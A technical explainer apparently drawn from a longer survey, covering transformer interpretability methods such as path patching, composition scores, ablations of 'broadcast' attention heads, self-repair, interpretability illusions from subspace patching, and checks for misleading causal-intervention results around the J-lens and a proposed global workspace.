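output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

Let f₀ double its input, let f₁ triple its input, and let x be 1. The stream holds 3 after the first layer, and the output is 9 + 3 = 12. Now suppose an experimenter changes the first layer's output from 2 to 4:

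- If everything afterwards responds to the change, the output is 15 + 5 = 20, so the total effect is 8.
- If the second layer still receives 3, the output is 9 + 5 = 14, so the direct effect is 2.
- If only the second layer receives the new value, the output is 15 + 3 = 18, so the indirect effect is 6.

The last of these measurements is an example of path patching, in which the experimenter changes what one component receives from another and holds the receiver's other inputs fixed. In a deeper model, the experimenter calculates what the receiver would get if only the sending component had changed, inserts that value into the receiver alone, and recomputes the layers after it.

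In a network of this kind, information can pass through or skip each layer, and each combination is a separate path. Two layers give four paths, and a hundred attention and MLP layers give 2¹⁰⁰. Nobody can test them all, so researchers usually work backwards from the output or start with a hypothesis. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) worked backwards through GPT-2 small on the sentences mentioned earlier, in which John gives a drink to Mary. It started with the attention heads that copy "Mary" to the output, then used path patching to find four earlier heads that make them attend less to "John".

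A plausible hypothesis can leave out most of the important paths. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a well-known account of how a small transformer repeats a phrase. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", the model predicts "athan". According to the account, one head records at the earlier "athan" that the previous token was "N", and a later head attends to that position and copies the token. The researchers kept only the paths this account requires and ran all other paths into the later heads on unrelated text. The account explained 28% of those heads' effect on the model's prediction error. Adding paths in which other first-layer heads pass on the same few tokens raised this to 49%.

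Path patching can also show that one group of components carries a representation between tokens. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text. They showed it a row of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked for the letter inside a particular shape, such as the star. At the word "star", 16 attention heads locate the star's panel. The answer comes several tokens later, so other heads have to carry the panel's location forward. The researchers found 16 of these relay heads by patching heads one at a time and keeping those with the largest effect.

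They then ran the model on one question while inserting the location from another. When only the relay heads could read the altered token, and nothing else from the altered run reached the model, the model gave the letter at the new location in 89.0% of cases. When the relay heads read the original values but the rest of the model ran with the altered location, the model gave the original answer in 99.8% of cases. The relay heads were therefore nearly sufficient and nearly necessary for carrying this information.

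Clamping the J-space, as in the previous section, is a coarser version of this test. It blocks every route through the J-space at once, so it doesn't show which components lie along those routes.

### Finding possible readers in the weights

Path patching takes at least one run of the model per route. Because a model's weights are the same for every prompt, a researcher can instead use them to check how every component would respond to a direction, without running the model on any text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does this in several ways.

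The first measure is MLP gain, which is how strongly the next MLP layer responds to a unit vector v, compared with a random unit vector r:

gain(v) = ‖MLP(v)‖ / median ‖MLP(r)‖

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, J-lens vectors have a gain of about 1 before the workspace layers. Their gain rises to about 10 within the workspace layers and falls again in the last few layers. For comparison, the directions that individual neurons in the preceding MLP write to have a gain of about 1 throughout.

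A gain of 10 could make up for the J-space's small share of the variance. When the J-space part has 10% of an activation's squared length, the remainder is three times as long. A linear MLP that multiplied the J-space part by 10 and the remainder by 1 would respond more than three times as strongly to the J-space part as to the remainder.

However, there are reasons to expect a high gain even without a shared workspace. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* shows that the J-lens favours directions whose effects grow across layers, stay similar from one token to the next, and are consistent across contexts. A direction that MLP layers amplify is more likely to have growing effects, so the J-lens's construction probably accounts for part of the gain. Random directions are also an easy comparison. In the same study's tests on open models, principal components affected the final layer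 much more than random directions did, and on Qwen3-14B all but the first five matched the J-lens directions. Measuring the MLP gain of principal components in Claude would be a stricter test. A large response also doesn't necessarily mean that the MLP is using the concept, because an MLP that was erasing the concept would respond strongly too.

The second measure concerns individual neurons. Each MLP neuron has a vector of input weights, and it responds most to activations that point along that vector. Anthropic's researchers took 12,000 sparse autoencoder features and sorted them into six equal groups by how closely they align with a few J-lens vectors. For each neuron, they found the feature whose direction best matched its input weights, and calculated

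share of a group = neurons whose best match is in the group / all neurons

If neurons treated all groups equally, each group would have a share of about 17%. At the layer with the strongest effect, the most J-space-aligned group had 42% and the least aligned had 6%. Among the groups in between, the more aligned ones also had larger shares.

The researchers drew 2,000 features each from the top 1% by alignment (the most aligned group) and the bottom half (the least aligned group). The result shows that a typical J-space-aligned feature is more likely to match a neuron than a typical unaligned one. In the full dictionary, the bottom half has fifty times as many features as the top 1%, so many more neurons would have their best match there. The result therefore doesn't mean that 42% of neurons are devoted to reading the J-space. Because a best match can still be weak, the researchers also added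 up, for each direction, the squared cosines that were too large to be likely by chance. The groups ranked in the same order.

They also repeated the matching without autoencoder features, using a pool that was half J-lens vectors and half directions from neurons in adjacent layers. J-lens vectors were the best match for about 15% of neurons before the workspace layers and 60% to 65% within them. In the version with autoencoder features, the preference for J-space-aligned directions was strongest early in the workspace for input weights and late for output weights. This would make sense if many neurons read the J-space as soon as it has content, and most writing to it happens later, as the model prepares its output.

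### Channels between attention heads

Researchers were using weights to look for communication between components well before the J-lens. An attention head uses query and key weights to decide which earlier tokens to attend to, and value and output weights to determine what to copy from them. The composition score measures how much of what one head writes another head is able to read. If W₁ is the matrix that produces the first head's output and W₂ is a matrix with which the second head reads the stream, the score is

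CS(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Talking Heads* found that this score was too noisy to identify pairs of GPT-2 heads that were already known to interact. The study then used singular value decomposition to split each head into 64 components, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. The connections became much clearer. In one of the heads that steer attention away from "John", a single component had a score with a name-copying head five standard deviations above the average for that head's components.

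A simple calculation shows why splitting the heads helps. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and each head can write in up to 64 directions. Suppose one head writes in 64 directions with equal strength, and another reads from 64 directions with equal strength. If the two sets of directions are unrelated, the score is about 0.036. If they share exactly one direction, the score rises only to about 0.039. But the single component that writes the shared direction scores 0.125, more than three times the score of an unrelated component.

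For the J-space, Anthropic's researchers adapted the score to a single direction. They passed the direction through each head's weights, measured the length of each result, and took the variance across heads. A high variance means some heads are specially suited to the direction. J-space-aligned directions scored far above unaligned ones on value and output weights, but only moderately above them on query and key weights. This suggests the J-space is more involved in what information attention moves than in which positions it reads from.

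### Why a connection in the weights may go unused

Weights show what a component would do with a direction if it received one. A head with ideal weights for copying "spider" copies nothing from a token it doesn't attend to. A neuron may also need a second signal before it responds. For example, if a neuron outputs max(0, a + b − 1), changing a from 0 to 1 has no effect when b is 0 but raises the output from 0 to 1 when b is 1. The gain measure applies directions to the MLP one at a time, so it can miss this dependence.

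A direction also matters only if the model's activations vary along it. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) points out that two models can behave identically on all the data they encounter and still respond differently to changes along directions in which their activations never vary. Measuring gain along such a direction would show a difference between the models that does not affect their behaviour.

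*Talking Heads* gives an example of a connection that stands out in the weights but seems to matter little. The study deleted one component at a time from four heads and measured how strongly a name-copying head still preferred "Mary" to "John". Deleting the component with the highest composition score generally weakened this preference by 7% to 14%. In one head, the deletion had no strong effect, possibly because other heads carried the same signal. That head also had a component with an unusually high score, and nothing in the weights indicated that the head would be different.

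### The heads that relay J-space content

Anthropic's researchers selected a group of attention heads that seemed suited to relaying J-space content between tokens, which they call broadcast heads. They chose these heads using the weight matrix W_OV, which converts what a head reads at one token into what it writes at another, and then ablated them.

The researchers scored each attention head in two ways. A head's gain is the average length of W_OV v over all J-lens vectors v, relative to random directions. Label preservation measures whether the head copies concepts without mixing them up. For example, when the head receives the J-lens vector for "spider", the researchers rank all the J-lens vectors by how closely they match its output. The head scores 1 if "spider" comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. They then subtract the head's score on random directions, so a head that copies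 everything equally well scores zero.

Each head gets a rank for gain and another for label preservation, and only the worse of the two counts. A head that came 2nd for gain and 50th for label preservation would count as 50th. The broadcast heads are the top 1% of heads in the workspace layers by this ranking, and most are in the first half of those layers.

As a check, the researchers rotated the entire set of J-lens vectors, which changes their directions but keeps the angles between them, and selected heads for the rotated set in the same way. These heads scored much lower on both measures, so the heads' fit to the J-space depends on the vectors' directions, not just the angles between them.

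The researchers then set the broadcast heads' outputs to zero at every token. As a control, they did the same to random sets of heads, with the same number in each layer.

| Measure | Broadcast heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 J-lens words that stay in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the most likely next token changes | 5% | 2% |
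| Rate of reporting an injected concept (0.54 without ablation) | 0.09 | Slightly above 0.54 |

The researchers conclude from the first two rows that these heads act on the contents of the J-space and not directly on the output. The figures support this less clearly than they seem to, because the effects on the J-space and on the output are about the same size relative to the control. Ablating the broadcast heads removed 33% of the top J-lens words, 2.4 times the 14% removed by ablating random heads, and changed 2.5 times as many next-token predictions. Both ablations changed few predictions, as is normal for ordinary text.

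The third row is stronger evidence because it measures behaviour, and random ablation did no harm. The J-lens vector is injected into the user's message, so some component has to carry the concept to the reply, and the broadcast heads appear to do most of this. Ablating them also reduced experiential language about a third as much as ablating the J-space did, while ablating random heads had almost no effect on it.

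However, the researchers chose these heads for their ability to copy J-lens vectors and then tested them with J-lens vectors. A concept that the model computed on its own might reach later components by other routes. Zeroing a head also removes everything else it carries. A test like the one Gandikota and colleagues ran would be more precise. It would replace "spider" with "ant" only in what the broadcast heads read, then check whether the model's answer about legs changes.

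### Tracing what causes attention on a single prompt

Other researchers have traced the connections a model uses on a particular prompt. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for the low-dimensional signals that make an attention head attend to one token rather than another. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) explain and refine the method.

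A head's attention from token d to token s depends on a score, x_dᵀ Ω x_s, where x_d and x_s are the activations at the two tokens and Ω combines the head's query and key weights. Singular value decomposition splits this score into a sum over channels:

score = Σ σₖ (x_d · uₖ)(vₖ · x_s)

Each channel k compares the amount of one direction, uₖ, at the first token with the amount of another, vₖ, at the second. Since x_d is a sum of earlier components' outputs, the score splits further into each component's contribution through each channel. The refined method ranks these contributions by their effect on the head's attention to token s, then removes them in order until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the head to attend there. Repeating this for the heads that wrote those signals traces a circuit back through the model, using the activations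 from a single forward pass.

Most of the signals that Franco and colleagues found used only one channel. The circuits were also much smaller than those from the original method. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, circuits in Gemma-2 2B averaged 215 connections, compared with 7,086 for the original method. So attention in these small models often depends on a few directions at a time, although different heads may use different ones.

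The models used many of the same heads for this task across four languages, but the signals between those heads were often specific to one language. Two tasks that use the same component therefore may not share a representation. The removal test measures only whether a head would attend elsewhere, not whether the model's answer would change. In a separate test, Franco and colleagues found that ablating the signals often affected performance, although it barely changed the residual stream.

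### An attribution graph for arithmetic

Explaining attention isn't enough to explain a calculation, because MLP layers may do much of the work. An attribution graph can include both. It is a map of the computation on one prompt, in which the nodes are parts of activations and each connection estimates how much one node influences a later one. To build such a graph with the J-lens, a researcher would split the activation at each layer and token into J-lens vectors and a remainder r:

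h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + r

If ∇s is the gradient of an output score s, the estimated influence of each named node is aᵢ(∇s · vᵢ), and the estimated influence of the remainder is ∇s · r.

For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the named nodes would include 21 and 42. The graph would connect 4 and 17 to 21, then 21 and 2 to 42, and 42 and 7 to the answer, 49. The remainder nodes would hold everything the J-lens doesn't name, such as the position of each digit or the fact that the model should output a number.

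Patching confirmed that Claude Opus 4.5 uses 21 and 42, but the remainder nodes could still have most of the influence in the graph. That would not contradict the patching results or the successful swaps on factual questions.

One reason is that much of the influence on an answer's score doesn't favour that answer over its rivals. Suppose the remainder raises the score of every two-digit number by 8 points, and the node for 42 raises the score of 49 by another 2. The remainder then accounts for 80% of the influence on 49's score. Replacing 42 with 46 moves the 2 points to 53, which now has 10 points to 49's 8, so the answer changes. The remainder doesn't affect the choice between 49 and 53 because it raises both scores equally. A researcher can avoid this problem by measuring influence on the difference between two answers' scores.

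The influence of a named node may also pass through unnamed ones. An MLP might read 42 and write a vector that has no name in the vocabulary, and a later layer might convert that vector into 49. If 42 adds 0.5 points directly and 3 points through the unnamed vector, a count based on the last node before the output would attribute 86% of the influence to the unnamed vector, even though all 3.5 points depend on 42. To detect this, a researcher has to trace each path back to its source, or hold the unnamed vector fixed while changing 42.

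Finally, J-lens vectors only estimate the directions that the model uses. If the J-lens vector for 42 has a cosine of 0.5 with the true direction, the named node receives only 0.5² = 25% of the influence, and the remainder receives the other 75%. A swap along the J-lens vector would be weaker than intended, but it could still change the answer when the two candidates have similar scores. The gain measurements suggest that the J-lens vectors are inexact. In the early workspace layers, the MLPs amplified the most J-space-aligned autoencoder features even more than the J-lens vectors, which Anthropic's researchers take as a sign that those features are closer to the directions the model uses.

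## How the measurements can mislead, and how to tell

A J-lens vector that only roughly matches the direction a model uses makes the model's dependence on a concept look too small. So does self-repair, in which later components make up for what an experimenter removes. The dependence can look too large if a patch opens a route the model doesn't normally use, if an activation becomes so unusual that the model breaks down, or if the experimenter picked the directions for their influence.

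### Imprecise directions

Suppose a model represents "spider" along a unit vector u, and the J-lens estimates this direction as v = 0.8u + 0.6e, where e is a perpendicular unit vector that has nothing to do with spiders. If the activation is 10u, its dot product with v is 8, so removing v leaves

10u − 8(0.8u + 0.6e) = 3.6u − 4.8e

More than a third of the concept remains, and the activation now contains an error larger than that remainder. Subtracting 12.5v instead of 8v would remove the concept completely, but the error would grow to −7.5e. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda expects such noise to matter more for interventions than for reading activations. A reading of 8 instead of 10 would probably still put "spider" near the top of the list.

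If ablating a direction does little but subtracting a larger multiple of it does much more, the direction may be imprecise. Nanda and two colleagues saw this pattern in Qwen 3.6 27B. On ambiguous sentences, the J-lens showed Chinese tokens that mean roughly "what does this mean". Ablating the directions for these tokens had little effect, but subtracting larger amounts made the model less likely to recognise puns or continue rhymes. For example, it normally explained the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but after the subtraction it praised eggs as a breakfast food. The team used the largest strength at which the text stayed coherent, so general damage to the model could also explain some of the effect.

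A useful check is to estimate the direction again with a method that makes different errors. Average differences in activations placed the intermediate results of Claude's arithmetic problem in the same layers as the J-lens did, and a shared error is unlikely to explain that agreement. Estimates of quantity depend more on the method. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* counted how many words from a list each model held in its workspace layers, first by J-lens rank and then by sparse reconstruction. Switching to the second method raised the count from 0.7 to 2.0 in Qwen, from 2.4 to 4.9 in Ouro and from 1.8 to 3.6 in Huginn. These counts vary too much to be treated as the models' memory capacity.

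### Self-repair

Researchers noticed self-repair early on in GPT-2 small. When they removed the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, backup heads did some of the copying instead. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described similar behaviour in larger models and called it the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda published the most systematic study of that period. They found late MLP neurons that counteract an earlier attention head's output, and do so less when an experimenter ablates that head. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

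Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that a single mechanism is responsible and that it operates before any ablation. Suppose a component adds 10 points to an answer's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 4, for a net contribution of 6. Ablating the component removes both effects, so the score falls by 6. The neuron has only stopped subtracting, but someone who expected a fall of 10 would conclude that it had repaired 4 points of damage.

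A single deletion can't distinguish such a counterweight from a backup that switches on after a loss, so the researchers varied the signal gradually. They asked four models to judge whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict. They then set the true-or-false signal in these neurons to different strengths λ, where 1 is normal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the opposite signal. A backup would contribute nothing extra until the signal fell below some level, whereas a counterweight's contribution should follow a straight line:

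contribution = b + γλ

Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero; 52 of those opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at strengths of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model). However, the researchers had selected directions associated with words for truth and falsity, so the proportion that oppose the signal may be different among other directions.

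If the later neuron is a counterweight, the ablation result is correct: the component contributes 6 points to the intact model, and the figure of 10 leaves out the neuron's opposing effect. Ablation understates the component's role only when a previously inactive backup takes over. There is some evidence for both mechanisms. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a token the model is already predicting, gradually stopped doing so, while backup heads contributed more. When the researchers blocked only the retrieval heads' direct input to these later heads, the copy-suppression heads still suppressed less, but the backup heads hardly responded. The backup response therefore depends on something other than the loss of that direct input.

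An experimenter can find idle backups by measuring the effect of ablating each component twice, first in the intact model and then with the main components ablated. In the OR circuit described earlier, removing B has no effect while A works, but destroys the behaviour once A is gone. Removing an irrelevant component has no effect in either case. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks components by how much their effect grows between the two measurements. On the sentences about Mary and John, this recovered the known backup heads in GPT-2 small, which measurements on the intact model alone can miss.

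### Repair in looped transformers

Repair is unusually clear in the looped transformers. Ouro, which runs its 48 layers four times, could rebuild one J-lens direction deleted during its second pass, but not ten. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, all 42 previously correct answers stayed correct after one direction was deleted, but only 6 did after ten were deleted. Removing ten directions for random words left 87% to 97% of answers unchanged across the three models, so the number of directions alone doesn't explain the loss.

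Swapping concepts showed the repair happening. Swaps during only the second pass produced the predicted answer in 21% of trials, compared with 38% for swaps during all of the last three passes. In the failed second-pass trials, the new answer fell from a median rank of 7 at the end of that pass to 44 by the end of the fourth, while the original answer returned to first place.

Swaps during the fourth pass alone also succeeded only 25% of the time, although no later pass could have undone them. In the failures, the original answer already ranked first when the pass began, and the swap raised the new answer only to a median rank of 11. A low success rate therefore doesn't show by itself that later computation undid a swap. To find out, an experimenter has to follow both answers through the layers after the intervention.

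Anthropic's researchers ablated the J-space of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every position across a band of layers, which leaves less opportunity for repair than ablating a single layer. Repair might still hide some of the J-space's influence on tasks where ablation made almost no difference, but it can't explain the large losses on two-step questions.

### Patches that open a dormant route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a tiny network to show how a patch can succeed without changing the representation the network uses. Given an input x, the network stores h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third coordinate carries the input to the output. The first also varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

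Take a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the third coordinate gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Now patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve the third coordinate. The two activations have dot products of 1/√2 and 5/√2 with v, so the patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0):

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so this patch also succeeds, by using the variation in the unread coordinate to activate the dormant one. If the experimenter patches both of these coordinates in full, the activation becomes (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1. So a one-dimensional patch can work even when patching a larger subspace that contains it doesn't change the output.

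MLP layers provide plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names in sentences about Mary and John. They searched the residual stream and one MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task. They measured what percentage of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A result above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

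| Patched representation | Preference removed | Preference removed without the disconnected part |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Entire MLP activation | −8% | Not applicable |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% |
| Entire residual stream | 123.6% | Not applicable |

The MLP direction appears to matter even though patching the entire MLP activation slightly helps the model. Most of the direction's effect also disappears when Makelov and colleagues remove the part of it that cannot affect later components, whereas the residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect. They confirmed the residual-stream direction's role by other means, and they argue that patches in the residual stream are less prone to this problem.

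### The reply and the current state of the dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test can also reject a good direction. In the tiny network, the third coordinate's direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the test wrongly classifies the direction as illusory.

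This result depends on the length of the remainder, which Makelov and colleagues rescale to a unit vector. Rescaling gives (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along that vector changes the output to 5, so the direction passes the test, contrary to Wu and colleagues' expectation that rescaling would strengthen their objection. The illusory direction also passes, because its rescaled remainder is the same vector. The tiny network's output depends on its activation along only one direction, so the rescaled test can't separate good directions from bad ones in that network. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test isn't a general definition of an illusion, though it can still be informative in a real MLP.

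Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is also partly convincing. The MLP patch made the model choose the other name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this signal, so shifting nearly half of the preference is substantial. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only return the other answer and would probably not generalise.

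More recently, *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) measures the problem by comparing each patch with a patch of the entire activation at the same place, which requires no choice of direction. The paper proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of the activation add up to the effect of patching the whole. If patching the whole raises an answer's score by 1 point and patching one part raises it by 3, patching the rest must lower it by about 2. The part's larger effect therefore doesn't show that it represents the concept more cleanly than the whole does.

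DAS often finds parts of an activation that have a larger effect than the whole activation, because its usual training objective rewards larger effects. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods of locating concepts, the median DAS score was two to three times the score for patching the whole activation. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the whole activation's effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. The excess can also occur without training. In most of their tasks, a difference of means had 0.88 times the effect of the whole activation and an average gradient had 0.93 times, but the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times.

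One recommended check is to compare the effect of patching the learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation. Another is to repeat the patch with the model's attention patterns frozen. In one test on a film review, a distributed alignment search (DAS) patch at the word "cherished" had more than eight times the effect of patching the whole activation. Freezing attention removed 89% of the DAS patch's effect, which showed that the patch had mainly worked by changing where the model attended. Comparing effect sizes can miss a dormant route if the two effects are similar. In the tiny network, patching v and patching the whole activation both change the output by 4.

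Whether a dormant route is an illusion is still a matter of interpretation. Wu and colleagues would regard a confirmed case as a discovery about the network's latent structure. That is reasonable when studying what a direction can make a model do, but influence through a normally idle route should not count when measuring how much the model's ordinary computation depends on the direction.

### How often patches use hidden routes

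Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added units that formed hidden routes in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The units were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' normal behaviour. Switching the units off let the researchers identify which successful patches had relied on them.

When the researchers trained DAS on the altered models to change "he" to "she" or the reverse, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on the planted units, except when the units kept every neuron within its normal range. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, where the model's own signal was strong, at most 7% of successes relied mainly on the planted units.

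Distance from natural activations is not a reliable way to identify patches that succeed through a hidden route. On the pronoun task, the false successes were closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen used a better check, which holds each later neuron within the range it has when the model gives the same answer naturally. A genuine success should still work under this restriction. The check caught 80% to 94% of false successes when individual neurons left their normal ranges, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual.

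In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches failed the test, with one exception. When a search was barred from using the task's main direction, about 30% of its successful patches for subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B failed. Standard patches therefore seem to rarely depend on visibly abnormal neurons, but nobody knows how often they depend on abnormal combinations.

The J-space experiments have some protection against dormant routes because they intervene in the residual stream and nobody trained the J-lens to change the answers in the tests. Huang and Hahn defend their own subspaces on similar grounds, and add that a method that looks for independent subspaces shouldn't produce the strongly related pair that the illusion requires. Another experiment split probes for intermediates into a J-space part and a remainder. Exchanging one part can have a larger effect than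 exchanging the whole probe only if the other part has an opposite effect. But exchanging the remainders changed 28% of answers in the predicted direction, which suggests that their effect was usually in the same direction as that of the J-space parts.

### Activations the model never produces

An intervention can also disrupt a model's computation without activating a pathway to any particular answer. Suppose two coordinates a and b are always equal in normal use, and a later neuron outputs max(0, a − b − 1), which is 0 on ordinary text. If an experimenter patches a from 3 to 5 and leaves b at 3, the neuron outputs 1. Both 3 and 5 are ordinary values, but this combination never occurs in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many intervention methods produce activations outside the natural distribution. This is harmless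 if the difference doesn't affect later layers.

General damage usually looks different from the loss of a concept. The model may write garbled text, fail at unrelated tasks, or give a wide variety of wrong answers instead of the predicted one. An ablation therefore needs a matched control. If the control does as much harm, the result provides little evidence about what the ablated directions represent. In the independent Gemma reproduction, ablating random directions did nearly as much harm.

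Some coordinates are essential to a model's predictions even though they carry almost no information about the particular text. In 2024, Sun and colleagues described massive activations, which are single values thousands of times larger than typical ones. They appear in a few fixed coordinates, often at the first token, and hardly change from one text to another. Setting them to zero ruins the model's predictions, but setting them to their average has almost no effect, so they behave like constants that the rest of the network needs. Removing outlier dimensions, which are coordinates that are unusually large across many tokens, can cause similar damage.

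Normalisation can make these measurements misleading. Before each attention or MLP layer, a transformer rescales its activation. Suppose the activation is (100, 3, 4), the first coordinate carries no information about the text, and the model divides the activation by its length, about 100.1. The last two coordinates become roughly 0.03 and 0.04. If an experimenter sets the first coordinate to zero, the length falls to 5 and the last two become 0.6 and 0.8. The next layer then receives them at about twenty times their usual strength.

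A large gap between the effects of replacing a coordinate with zero and replacing it with its average is a warning sign. Researchers often leave out the first tokens of a text. Nanda's team skipped four when calculating Jacobians because those tokens had such large activations, and the looped-transformer study skipped sixteen. The J-space ablation in Sonnet sets amounts to zero, so it could in principle disturb a massive activation. Disturbing one should damage nearly everything the model does, but Sonnet's scores on exam questions and sentiment hardly changed.

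### Directions chosen for their influence

Choosing directions for their large measured effects can make noise look like a real effect. Suppose 1,000 directions have no effect, and each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 1. The largest measured effect will typically be above 3, but measuring that direction again on new prompts would give a result near zero. The J-lens avoids this problem because it averages over ordinary text, and the researchers tested it on other prompts.

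But a more basic circularity remains, because *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines J-lens vectors by their average effect on the model's outputs. Interventions along them should therefore change outputs more than interventions along typical directions. This weakens four of the findings described earlier: the J-lens's advantage over the older lenses in ablations, the strong response of MLP layers to J-lens vectors, the ability of J-space parts to change verbal reports, and the effect of ablating the broadcast heads. These results may all be correct, but their size depends partly on how the researchers chose the vectors or heads.

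Task selectivity is harder to explain by built-in influence. The J-lens comes from ordinary text, so built-in influence should make J-space ablation especially disruptive there. But ablation left most next-token predictions on ordinary text unchanged, while accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero. The rule that spares likely next tokens doesn't easily explain this difference either, because it protects answers to two-step questions as well as ordinary predictions.

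Specific swapped answers are also good evidence, because nothing in the definition of the "ant" vector favours "6".

Circular selection doesn't explain the clamp result either, because the researchers didn't choose the J-space directions for their ability to carry the remainder's influence to a different word. Circularity is more of a concern in the comparison between 61% for the J-space parts and 28% for the remainders, because the J-space parts were selected for their general influence on outputs, which gives them an advantage.

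The random-word control in the looped-transformer study is a useful example for future tests. Like the main test, it removed J-lens directions, so it shared their built-in influence, yet most answers survived. However, the control and the main test probably made changes of different sizes.

### Nonlinear maps that do the computing

J-lens directions are fixed before the test begins, but some methods learn a map from activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues showed that if the map can be any nonlinear function, it can match almost any algorithm to any network. With such a map, a successful match is not evidence about how the network works.

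Suppose a network has separately memorised how many legs each of four animals has, and does not represent whether an animal is an insect. A researcher wrongly believes that it does, and uses the following map.

| Activation for | First variable | Second variable | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | Arachnid | 1 | 8 |
| Tick | Arachnid | 2 | 8 |
| Ant | Insect | 1 | 6 |
| Bee | Insect | 2 | 6 |

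To test the hypothesis, the researcher uses the map to convert the "spider" activation into (arachnid, 1), replaces "arachnid" with "insect", and converts (insect, 1) back into an activation. The result is the activation for "ant", and the network outputs 6, as predicted. Every other exchange also gives the predicted answer. The four activations only need to be different for this to work, because the map itself supplies the classification.

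Restricting a method to linear maps removes much, but not all, of this freedom. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Sutter and colleagues observed that even a linear map can score higher than the network's own accuracy, perhaps because the map learns part of the task. A researcher can test for this by training the same kind of map on a network with random weights, or on arbitrary labels. If the map succeeds there too, its success on the real network is not evidence for the proposed algorithm. The coordinate swap is much less flexible, because it exchanges two amounts along directions that the J-lens determined from other text.

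### A short checklist

| Result | What to check |
|---|---|
| Ablation has little effect | Remove more directions, cover more layers and positions, and estimate the direction by a second method |
| The effect fades in later layers | Follow the old and new answers through those layers, and repeat the ablation with likely backups removed |
| A small part has more effect than the whole activation | Report both effects, and repeat the patch with attention frozen |
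| A trained direction flips the answer | Test it on new prompts, and hold later neurons within their natural ranges |
| Many unrelated abilities fail | Compare with a matched control, and replace the amounts with averages instead of zeros |
| Directions chosen for influence turn out to be influential | Look for effects that the selection doesn't predict, such as a specific new answer |
| A flexible map fits the proposed algorithm | Fit the same kind of map to a random network |

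## How the answer changes with the task and the model

A model may use the same fact for very different tasks. Given a Spanish passage, for example, it must use the fact that the text is in Spanish both to continue the passage and to name a famous author who wrote in that language. If both tasks depend on the same few directions, changing those directions should affect both. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes two experiments that test this by varying the task while keeping the information the same.

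### Swapping the language of a passage

Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages whose language was obvious but never stated, and asked it to perform several tasks on each. They then repeated every task while swapping the J-lens vector for the passage's language with the vector for another language. The table shows what happened when they swapped Spanish for French.

| Task | Answer without the swap | Answer with the swap |
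|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway through | Yes | Yes |

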